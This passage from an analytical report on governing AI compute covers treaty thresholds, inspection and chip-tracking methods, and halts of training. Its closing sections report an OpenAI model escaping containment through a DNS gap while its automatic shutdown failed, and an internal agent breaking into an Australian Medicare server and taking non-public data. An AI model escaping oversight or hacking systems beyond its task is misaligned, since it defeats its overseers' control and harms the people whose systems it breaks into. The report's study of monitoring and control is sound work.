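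| Number of sites | Few enough to monitor, with further consolidation if the technical body requests it |

The threshold of 16 follows from the limits on training. At half of their 8-bit rating, 16 H100s perform

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second.

A small undeclared cluster would need about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and a hundred times as long, or two years, to reach 10²⁴. Its owner could therefore do a run that should have had approval, but a banned run would be very slow. Ten hidden clusters working together without any loss of efficiency would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, which is why the draft forbids owners to link small clusters.

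The threshold would become inadequate if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. To remain equally strict, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and below one after about two and a half years. They address this with the restriction on research, but compliance with it would be much harder to verify than the location of a data center.

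Article V of the draft would bring chips together within each country, without moving them to one country or spreading them more evenly among countries. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger facilities and use them remotely. Like the 1946 plan, the draft relies on known sites and outside inspectors, but it doesn't include that plan's strategic balance among countries.

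Oversight of large sites depends on what inspectors can see from hour to hour. If Colossus 2 could use all its chips for one run at half their rated performance, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes. Inspectors couldn't detect that from a register updated every 90 days. Another article of the draft therefore requires continuous monitoring at declared sites, which could include inspectors, cameras, power measurements and devices that can disable the chips remotely. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

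Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate while the others made sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. The others would get a year's warning only if the departing country obeyed the agreement until it left. The consultants of 1946, by contrast, thought they could rely on a delay that even a country that cheated would face.

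Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping AI chips may make breakout too fast. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips because existing AI is valuable and countries are more likely to accept a less costly treaty. They are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

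### An international organization or a coalition of democracies

A more centralized proposal would create an international organization to control most frontier compute. The organization would start with the largest existing training sites and gradually consolidate them into one or a very few sites. Only it could do AI research above a certain amount of compute, and member states would use its models for approved purposes. The proposal follows the example of the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries, some of them recent enemies, put their coal and steel industries under a common authority.

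Member states could switch off compute remotely if a minority of them, perhaps 30 percent, voted to. In a body of 20 members, six governments could stop a project even if its host and all the others wanted to continue. This would make it hard for a host to protect its own dangerous project. It would also let six governments threaten to switch off the compute in a dispute unrelated to safety.

The proposal relies on these switches more than on geography. If the organization starts with today's largest sites, its first sites will be in the United States, and an American government determined to seize them would try to disable the switches first. Setting up the organization quickly would also be difficult. The Coal and Steel Community took a little over two years to go from the first public proposal in May 1950 to working institutions, which was fast for a treaty. At the current rate of growth,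 the world's AI compute would increase more than eightfold in that time.

In their Carnegie paper on data center costs, Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend much looser cooperation. They want democracies to approve one another's data center investments faster, secure scarce minerals together, do joint research on AI safety and security, and adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting. They don't propose an international owner or inspections by rivals. Besides improving safety, they want democracies to control the AI supply chain and stay ahead of authoritarian countries, partly because they think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures.

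A coalition like this could improve oversight among its members even if China never joined, since they could share incident reports without a treaty with China. But it would do little to limit American power. If every country except China joined, the coalition would have 90 percent of the world's AI compute, and the United States would have 80 percent of the coalition's. The other members would need four times their present compute to match the American total. A more successful coalition would also leave China facing a larger imbalance and give it a stronger reason to build in secret.

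*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that countries outside the two leading powers could also build frontier AI together. Pooling their 18 percent of the world's AI compute would give them a serious project and bargaining power.

### A model of seizure

A simple model can show how much balance would help. One host takes control of all the compute on its territory, a share s of the world's total, and uses it for a forbidden project. The other countries keep 1 − s. Let W be the time the project would take with all the world's compute. The host then needs W/s, and the others, if they pool their chips to build the same thing, need W/(1 − s). The longest the others can wait before starting and still finish at the same time is

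D = W/s − W/(1 − s).

| | s = 0.72 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Host's compute compared with everyone else's | 2.6 times as much | One-third as much |
| Host finishes after | 1.4 W | 4 W |
| Others finish after | 3.6 W | 1.3 W |
| Longest the others can wait (D) | Already too late by 2.2 W | 2.7 W |

The host wins with 72 percent of the compute even if everyone else starts on the same day, but loses with 25 percent as long as the others respond in time. The threshold is 50 percent, so a fall in the American share from 72 to 60 percent would reduce the advantage without removing it.

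The 25 percent case depends on the other countries acting together. If four countries each have a quarter of the world's compute and three of them work separately against the fourth, each has only as much compute as the fourth, and any delay would put that country behind. If two hosts conspire, they have as much compute as the other two combined.

Ownership could upset the balance too. Suppose the United States and China each had a quarter of the world's compute, and American companies ran 48 percent of the remaining half, the same share as they now have of data center investment abroad. Washington could then try to direct

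0.25 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.49

of the total. The governments hosting those data centers could resist by taking them over, but they would need to do so quickly and have people who could run them. The consultants of 1946 avoided this difficulty by giving the plants an international owner.

More hosts also mean more governments that might attempt a seizure. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one of four tried would be about 3.9 percent. Spreading compute over four countries would then reduce the expected harm only if it made each attempt less than about a quarter as damaging. It might, because in the model a host with a quarter of the compute would lose to a united response. But a failed seizure could still set off a dangerous race.

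Even if the United States received no new chips while the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, its share would still take about 13 months to fall from 72 to 25 percent. No American government is likely to accept such a freeze while its rivals catch up. The alternative is to move about 17 million H100-equivalents abroad, nearly 12 times the number at Colossus 2.

### Whether AI would give a year's warning

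The model measures time in multiples of W, so the length of the warning depends on the size of the forbidden project. Running at half their 8-bit rating, the world's roughly 37 million H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times California's threshold, in about 3.2 days. A host with a quarter of them would need 12.6 days. The other countries would need 4.2 days, which would leave them 8.4 days to notice the seizure, agree on a response and start their own run.

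The others would have a full year only if the project needed about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 4,000 times California's threshold. The time available for a project of fixed size also shrinks as chips accumulate. If the world's compute grows 2.6-fold, it falls from 8.4 days to 3.2.

These figures overstate how fast a host could move, because it couldn't immediately combine every chip in the country into one training run, and a new kind of model may need months of experiments that extra chips can't fully replace. But the host might already have a nearly finished model, or have started in secret before the open seizure. Chips also need no conversion, whereas a government that seized a plant in 1946 would still have had to produce the material and build the bombs.

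In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country would move nearly all its chips into data centers open to the other's auditors. The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Other countries would get data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, but little say in the rules.

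According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), Plan A would put American data centers in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted permission from the other to keep running, and each country could destroy the other's data centers if it detected a violation. The 1946 consultants wanted each major power to have dangerous plants at home, so that a seizure elsewhere would leave it no worse off. Plan A would instead put each power's chips within its rival's reach, so that a violator would lose them.

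Forethought doubts that the threat would work in time. The worry is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster. Plan A lets the world's compute grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make such an explosion about five times as fast, so one that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A government that took several days to confirm a violation could then be too late to stop it.

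The victim might also decide not to retaliate. If the United States broke the deal in 2040 and China responded, both would lose their active data centers and keep only the chips they had in storage. Forethought calculates that China's compute would fall from about half of the American total to a tenth, so China might prefer to join the race instead of retaliating. A third power makes matters worse, because China might be the only country able to reach some of Europe's data centers, and the United States would then have to rely on China to stop a European violation.

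Host countries may not cooperate either. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places for other people's data centers. He argues that host governments have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees. A host government could also threaten to seize the data centers, which is the problem that led the consultants to strategic balance.

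So countries probably wouldn't have a year's warning of a forbidden AI project once chips were plentiful and the project was nearly finished. They could have that warning if they kept the total amount of compute low, stored some chips where nobody could use them quickly, or stopped development well short of the dangerous level. Dividing today's fast-growing stock of chips among more countries would not provide it.

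### The factual disagreements

People who favor one jurisdiction, people who fear capture and people who want a balance among countries disagree partly about values, such as how far to trust the American government, but they also make different factual assumptions.

The case for spreading sites across several countries depends partly on how quickly a government could turn seized chips into a decisive advantage. If that took a year, a balance among countries would leave time to respond, but if it took a week, catching violations before they became open would be better protection, wherever the chips were. The case also depends on whether a country that finished second could still defend itself. A country with fewer atomic bombs can deter one with more, but nobody knows whether the same is true of advanced AI.

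The answer also depends on whether foreign inspectors could tell what chips were doing without learning a developer's secrets. If they could, much of the world might accept American data centers under international inspection, as long as the United States kept letting inspectors in. If they couldn't, other countries would have more reason to want their own chips. The answer depends, too, on whether a few large sites are easier to monitor than many small ones.

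The case for one jurisdiction depends on its government using its powers when necessary. The revocation of federal reporting requirements in 2025 is evidence that the US government might not, although the state laws passed since then count in favor of American institutions more broadly. For oversight to work across several host countries, they would need to enforce a common standard and act together against a violator within days. If they instead competed for data centers or hesitated in a crisis, spreading out the compute would weaken the one government able to act and leave no working system in its place.

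## Are a few very large sites easier to monitor?

A large AI data center is much easier to find than a small one, but it isn't necessarily easier to count the chips inside it or learn what they are being used for. These tasks need different methods.

### Finding a site

Researchers at Epoch AI usually learn of a new data center from a company announcement, news story or social media post, and then look for it on satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. When the researchers read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found a group of large buildings and recognized them because they looked like an Amazon site in Indiana.

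Permits provide some information that images can't. Backup generators burn diesel, so an American data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and power of the generators. It may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of additional buildings planned.

To estimate a site's size, the researchers look mainly at the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From the fans alone, Epoch AI estimated that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's rule of thumb, every 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

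144,480 / 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 megawatts.

Epoch AI expects its estimate of the electrical power available for computing at a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. Its researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Converting power into compute adds more uncertainty, because images don't show which chips are inside. Unless the company has named the chips, the researchers assume they are the ones the owner was buying about three months earlier.

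A series of satellite images can show whether a building is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. In a June 2025 image, the first building's cooling fans left colored smears because the blades were turning and the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, there was water vapor over that building's cooling towers but not over those of another building, where a crane was still in place, so the researchers counted only the first as running. By August 2026 they judged that three buildings were running, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. They expected a fourth to bring the total to 104,000 in late December.

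Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent. By late November it covered 99 sites, and the estimated share for December 3 was 46 percent. The latest 13 sites therefore raised the share by only about two percentage points, compared with about 15 for the first 13, although the world's stock of chips also grew in the meantime. If the remaining 54 percent, about 20 million H100-equivalents, were at sites averaging 50,000 each, there would be 400 of them. Some of those sites are not secret, because Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024.

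The coverage figure is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. It also depends on an estimate of total chip sales, so someone who had only the images could not tell how much was missing.

Coverage of China is limited. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of the same data, are Chinese, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. The satellite method works in China once researchers know where to look, as Horinger shows, but they probably lack the permits and company statements that lead them to American sites. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so a government can presumably find more than Epoch AI can.

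### How detection changes with size

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centers may occupy ordinary buildings in cities and lack the equipment that makes large ones recognizable. Even at large sites, the substation may be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates. The study compared images of one site in the Emirates and one in Memphis with the companies' announcements, and found that official construction timelines weren't reliable on their own. The Federation recommends satellite images as one layer of verification for a future AI agreement.

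How much compute a limit in megawatts allows depends on the efficiency of the chips. A hundred megawatts supports about 118,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2, but only about 48,000 at Horinger, which uses Huawei's less efficient chips. As chips improve, more compute fits into a site too small to recognize from space.

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues rate methods for detecting chip clusters of different sizes. These are their ratings for one government checking another, along with their deadline for registering each size of cluster and the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A dash means that they don't list the method as useful.

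| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – |
| Chip sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
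| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Deadline for registering | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 100 |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 11.7 days | 117 days |

As sites shrink from 10,000 chips to 100, the methods that work from a distance stop working, and governments have to rely on paperwork and people. Inspections remain useful at every size in the table, but mainly to confirm a suspicion, so inspectors need other evidence to decide which sites to visit.

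The rating for satellite monitoring of clusters with 10,000 H100-equivalents looks optimistic. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, such a cluster needs only about 8 megawatts, far below the size the Federation of American Scientists focuses on.

Small clusters are also slower, which partly offsets the difficulty of finding them. A cluster of 1,000 chips that began a banned run on the day the treaty took effect would need 11.7 days to reach the limit, and authorities are supposed to register it by day 10. The deadlines for clusters of 10,000 and 100 chips leave similarly narrow margins. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit within three hours, so for the largest sites any deadline after the treaty takes effect is too late. Under the draft, governments are therefore expected to be tracking clusters above 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect.

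### Counting the chips

Inspectors inside a known data center can count racks and compare serial numbers with the operator's list, and they don't have to check every chip. Suppose the list shows a million chips but 1,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, are missing. A random sample of n chips includes at least one of the missing ones with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which reaches 95 percent at about 3,000 checks.

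If the same million chips were split equally among ten sites, and all 1,000 missing chips belonged to one of them, that site would be missing 1 percent of its chips, and 300 checks there would be enough. But the inspectors wouldn't know which site it was, so they would have to make 300 checks at each, or 3,000 in all. Keeping all the chips at one site would save them nine trips, but they would still have to make 3,000 checks.

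Guarding the chips afterward may take fewer people if the chips are at fewer sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. If each site needs one post, ten sites need about 50 people and one site needs about five, although a very large site may need several posts.

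Chips that nobody has a record of are a harder problem. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 45 percent of the compute at Colossus 2, the largest single site, and roughly a third of all the AI compute China had at the time. The top of the range is more than all the compute at Colossus 2.

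Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. One starts from prosecutors' and journalists' reports of diverted or missing chips, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth to a front company that sent servers on to China. Epoch reduced the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may not have reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, most likely about a quarter, partly because that is roughly the detection rate for tax evasion. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

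The second estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000, and got a median of 700,000. The two estimates are rough, but they start from opposite ends of the trade and agree fairly well, which is some reason to believe them. Still, their combined range spans 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which is nearly the capacity of Colossus 2.

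Comparing import records with an on-site count of chips can reveal a discrepancy that neither would show alone. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it visited to catalogue the company's servers. The difference of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, and the researchers allowed for the possibility that none went to China.

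Putting declared chips into fewer buildings wouldn't locate smuggled ones. One Chinese vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and satellites can't detect a cluster of that size. Consolidation would help indirectly. If all lawful clusters had to be in declared buildings, any cluster found elsewhere would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to determine its purpose. To count chips, Scher and Thiergart would rather track them from the factory than search for secret data centers, since only a few factories make them. This method depends on chip supply being concentrated, and it works equally well whether the chips end up at ten sites or a thousand.

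### Learning what the chips are doing

Even if inspectors count every chip correctly, they still don't know what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues propose compute accounting to address this. The operator declares all the work its chips have done, and inspectors check that the declared work is real and that it adds up to all the time the chips had available.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 specialists, describe six largely independent sources of evidence. Three use hardware, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, employees interviewed by inspectors, and intelligence agencies. Governments could use the three human sources with little preparation, though nobody knows how reliable they would be.

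Network taps copy the data passing between chips, so that a secure computer can compare it with the declared work. Sensors outside the chips measure quantities such as power use. Inspectors can then rerun random samples of the declared work on a small cluster that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They can also calculate whether all the declared work accounts for the power used. The taps and sensors could be added to existing data centers.

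The remaining source of evidence is security features inside the chips. With secure boot, a chip runs only approved system software, which can keep a log of its work. Confidential Computing, which some AI chips already have in a limited form, lets an inspector test a developer's model without seeing the model or showing the developer the test, and it reveals only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic.

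*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table combines some of those ratings with judgments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What an inspector learns | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site visits | How many chips are present, and of what type | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Which customer used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
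| Power meters for the whole site | Roughly how hard the site is working | Usable now |
| Software that classifies workloads | Whether chips are probably training a model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Limited connections between groups of chips | That the chips can't efficiently join one large training run | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Needs research |
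| Rerunning samples of training | Whether a model came from the declared code and data | Needs research |
| Meters inside chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research |

The monitoring methods that are ready mostly measure how much computing a site does. Most of the methods that could convince a rival government of what the site is computing need more research. Ansari calls this a structural mismatch, because a treaty would most need the least mature methods.

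Limited connections are an exception. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry text answers to customers but not the much larger corrections to the model that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables but not to anyone's code. Ansari is more doubtful, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips.

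In tests, software that classified workloads using measurements such as power use and network traffic identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, according to Ansari. But the operators in those tests had no reason to mislead anyone, and at the largest sites even a small error rate would leave a lot of computing misclassified.

### One percent of a very large site

Suppose that inspectors can explain 99 percent of the chip time at a site with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 2, over 90 days. The other 1 percent is equivalent to 14,750 H100s running throughout. At half precision and 40 percent of their rated speed, they perform

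14,750 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about 45 times the draft treaty's limit on a training run and nearly half of California's threshold for frontier models. The figure would double at 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Even at 16-bit precision, the unexplained chips could exceed the treaty's limit in two days.

The missing 1 percent may have an innocent explanation. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically draw only 60 to 80 percent of their maximum power, because chips stand idle or need maintenance. Records of idle time are easy to get slightly wrong. But if inspectors couldn't explain the 1 percent, they couldn't rule out a banned training run. To rule one out at this site, they would have to account for all but about 0.02 percent of the chip time.

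The next table divides the same chips equally among more sites, again with 1 percent unexplained at each.

| | One site | Ten sites | 46 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at each site | 1,475,000 | 147,500 | 32,000 |
| Unexplained FLOP at each site in 90 days | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 × 10²³ |
| Compared with the treaty's limit | 45 times | 4.5 times | Just below |
| Unexplained FLOP in total | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

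The total unexplained time is the same in every column, but with ten sites it is split about equally among them. A training run that used all of it would have to work across ten sites, which is technically harder and would involve more people who might report it. But each site's share is still more than four times the limit. It would take 46 sites to make each share too small for a banned run.

Ten sites might also produce a more accurate total. If the inspectors' errors are random and unrelated from site to site, some will be too high and others too low. With a typical error of 1 percent at each of ten equal sites, the typical error in the total is

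1% / √10 ≈ 0.32%,

or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is still 14 times the limit. Inspectors could get the same benefit at a single site by measuring ten halls separately, so the advantage comes from independent measurements and has little to do with distance. If all the meters shared the same fault, neither arrangement would help.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and warn that sampling may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. At the largest site, 1 percent of capacity is nearly 15,000 chips for three months, a violation the methods are meant to catch. If the same capacity were divided equally among ten sites, 1 percent of one site would be about 1,500 chips, near the bottom of the range the methods were designed for. Inspectors therefore have to measure larger sites to within a smaller percentage,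 a difficulty they also face at large nuclear plants. A few large sites would need fewer sets of monitoring equipment but more accurate measurements.

### Chips that report on themselves

Most monitoring methods available today require someone to visit the building. If chips could reliably report their own work and location, the number of buildings and the countries they were in would matter less.

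Checking a chip's location is the easier part. A server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Timings from several servers narrow the area. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check would reveal only the chip's general area. Scher and Thiergart count that as an advantage, because a government might accept a check that doesn't reveal exactly where its data centers are.

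Measuring a chip's work is harder. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and another government would have little reason to trust them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, which would take another 4 years to become widespread. If the work began now, inspectors could rely on the meters between 2032 and 2034.

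Older chips would still have to be monitored in other ways. If every new chip had a meter and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips without one would make up 38 percent of the stock after one year and 2 percent after four. But their number wouldn't fall unless owners scrapped them. If meters arrived in mid-2028, more than 150 million H100-equivalents would already be in use without them, and inspectors would have to know where those were.

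With working meters, inspectors could read signed reports from chips anywhere, and ten thousand chips would produce the same reports whether they were at one site or spread over twenty. Ansari argues that the realistic goal is hardware that shows signs of tampering, so inspectors would still have to visit occasionally to look for those signs. Governments would also have to trust whoever made the chip, and Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of this approach. China, for example, might not accept a report from a meter that Nvidia designed. Meters would therefore make the location of chips less important and the concentration of chip supply more important.

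### What being in one country adds

Gathering chips at a few very large sites makes the sites much easier to find and saves inspectors some of the travel and guarding needed to count the chips. It doesn't help inspectors learn what the chips are doing, at least when measurements are accurate only to within a certain percentage.

Having all the sites in one country doesn't change these calculations. A satellite can find ten large sites in ten countries as easily as ten in Texas, and 1 percent of the chip time is the same amount anywhere. Foreigners do find American sites more easily because local governments in the United States publish so many permits, but that advantage depends on American law and wouldn't apply if the chips were in another country.

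Concentrating compute in one country simplifies access for both its own regulator and foreign inspectors. Scher and Thiergart point out that centralizing compute reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate. Easier access matters most for learning what the chips are doing, because inspectors need to be on site or have equipment there until chips can report their own activity.

The same dependence makes a refusal more damaging. If the United States turned inspectors away today, they would lose access to 72 percent of the world's compute, compared with 10 percent if ten countries had equal shares and one refused. The inspectors could still find most of the largest American sites from space and estimate how many chips were inside, but they would have to rely on whistleblowers and spies to learn what the chips were being used for.

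## Halts, outages and attacks when computing is in few places

A government can shut down a data center most easily within its own borders. But in 2026, companies carried out the main halts in frontier AI work, mostly through software. Having most compute in one country did little to speed up those halts.

### OpenAI's pause and its stop system

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. OpenAI had meant to keep the model offline, but it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into network addresses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone ended the run by hand about two and a half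 hours later.

OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Frontier training now has no live internet access. OpenAI planned to replace the model that got out with one from a new training run.

This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August it had stopped some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks after judging that its unreleased model Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed it to pausing at that level, according to Fortune (2026). The framework is voluntary in the United States, but the EU AI Act requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind, according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). So the law that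 came closest to requiring the August pause was from outside the country where OpenAI has its largest sites.

In November OpenAI described a system for stopping models faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system connects all the company's research inference and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. Monitoring software sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software keeps a temporary copy of the permissions. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

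If Control Room had worked as described on September 20, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the breach instead of nearly three hours. Nearly all of those 19 minutes would have gone to noticing the problem and responding to the alert.

The location of the chips would have made almost no difference. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers a second and can reach the other side of the world in a tenth of a second. Control Room can stop jobs quickly because every job needs permission from the same system, and this would work just as well if the jobs ran in ten countries. A regulator that wanted its own connection to such a system would need authority over OpenAI, but not over the territory where the chips were.

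How easily an official could halt the whole industry depends more on how many companies control the chips than on how many buildings hold them. The five largest sites have at most about 13 percent of the world's AI compute, but five American companies own 71 percent. An official with the authority to halt everything could therefore stop more computing by calling those five companies than by closing the five largest sites. The official would need to enter the buildings only if a company refused or the software failed.

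Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, but sharing a jurisdiction also didn't lead them to stop together. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some of its training by early September. OpenAI's August pause had ended by then, and its September pause had not yet begun. A federal order could have made both companies stop on the same day, but there was none.

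### Who knew about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one without a public model's usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then made the Medicare server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

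OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or set up lasting access, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, considered the direct effects minor. But there was a long delay in telling his government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of that delay from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The dates for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and for the first call to OpenAI come from the *Guardian*'s reporting, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

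| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | 84 |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the weakness and tells the Signals Directorate | 88 |
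| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies have been told | 92 |
| September 22 | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

Some accounts put the delay before OpenAI's email at 84 days, counting from June 18, the date in the United States when the breach happened.

The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI had not recognized what had happened. It found the breach only when it reviewed what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs, after another of its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. At least 29 more days passed before Australia learned of the breach, and the Australian government then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

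OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared early findings. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and later said that Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. The warning eventually came at 2:42 a.m., in a five-paragraph email to an address where the public reports security flaws.

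Better arrangements inside Australia could have saved about a week, and a rule requiring OpenAI to tell the victim within a day of finding a breach could have saved four weeks. Neither would have helped with the first 54 days, when the only remedy was for OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely.

The location of the chips mattered less. If the agent had been running on chips in Sydney, Australian police could have sought a warrant to seize them, but they didn't know about the incident for the first 83 days. The US government had authority over OpenAI throughout, but it would also have needed to know about the incident before it could demand the records. California's 15-day reporting rule probably didn't apply, because it covers incidents that hurt people or reveal a greater risk of catastrophe. Even if it had applied, the report would have gone to California.

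The company's nationality mattered more once the breach was public. Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman directly (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). He also said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney on October 6, and Altman did not attend (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). An Australian committee has no practical way to compel an executive in California to attend.

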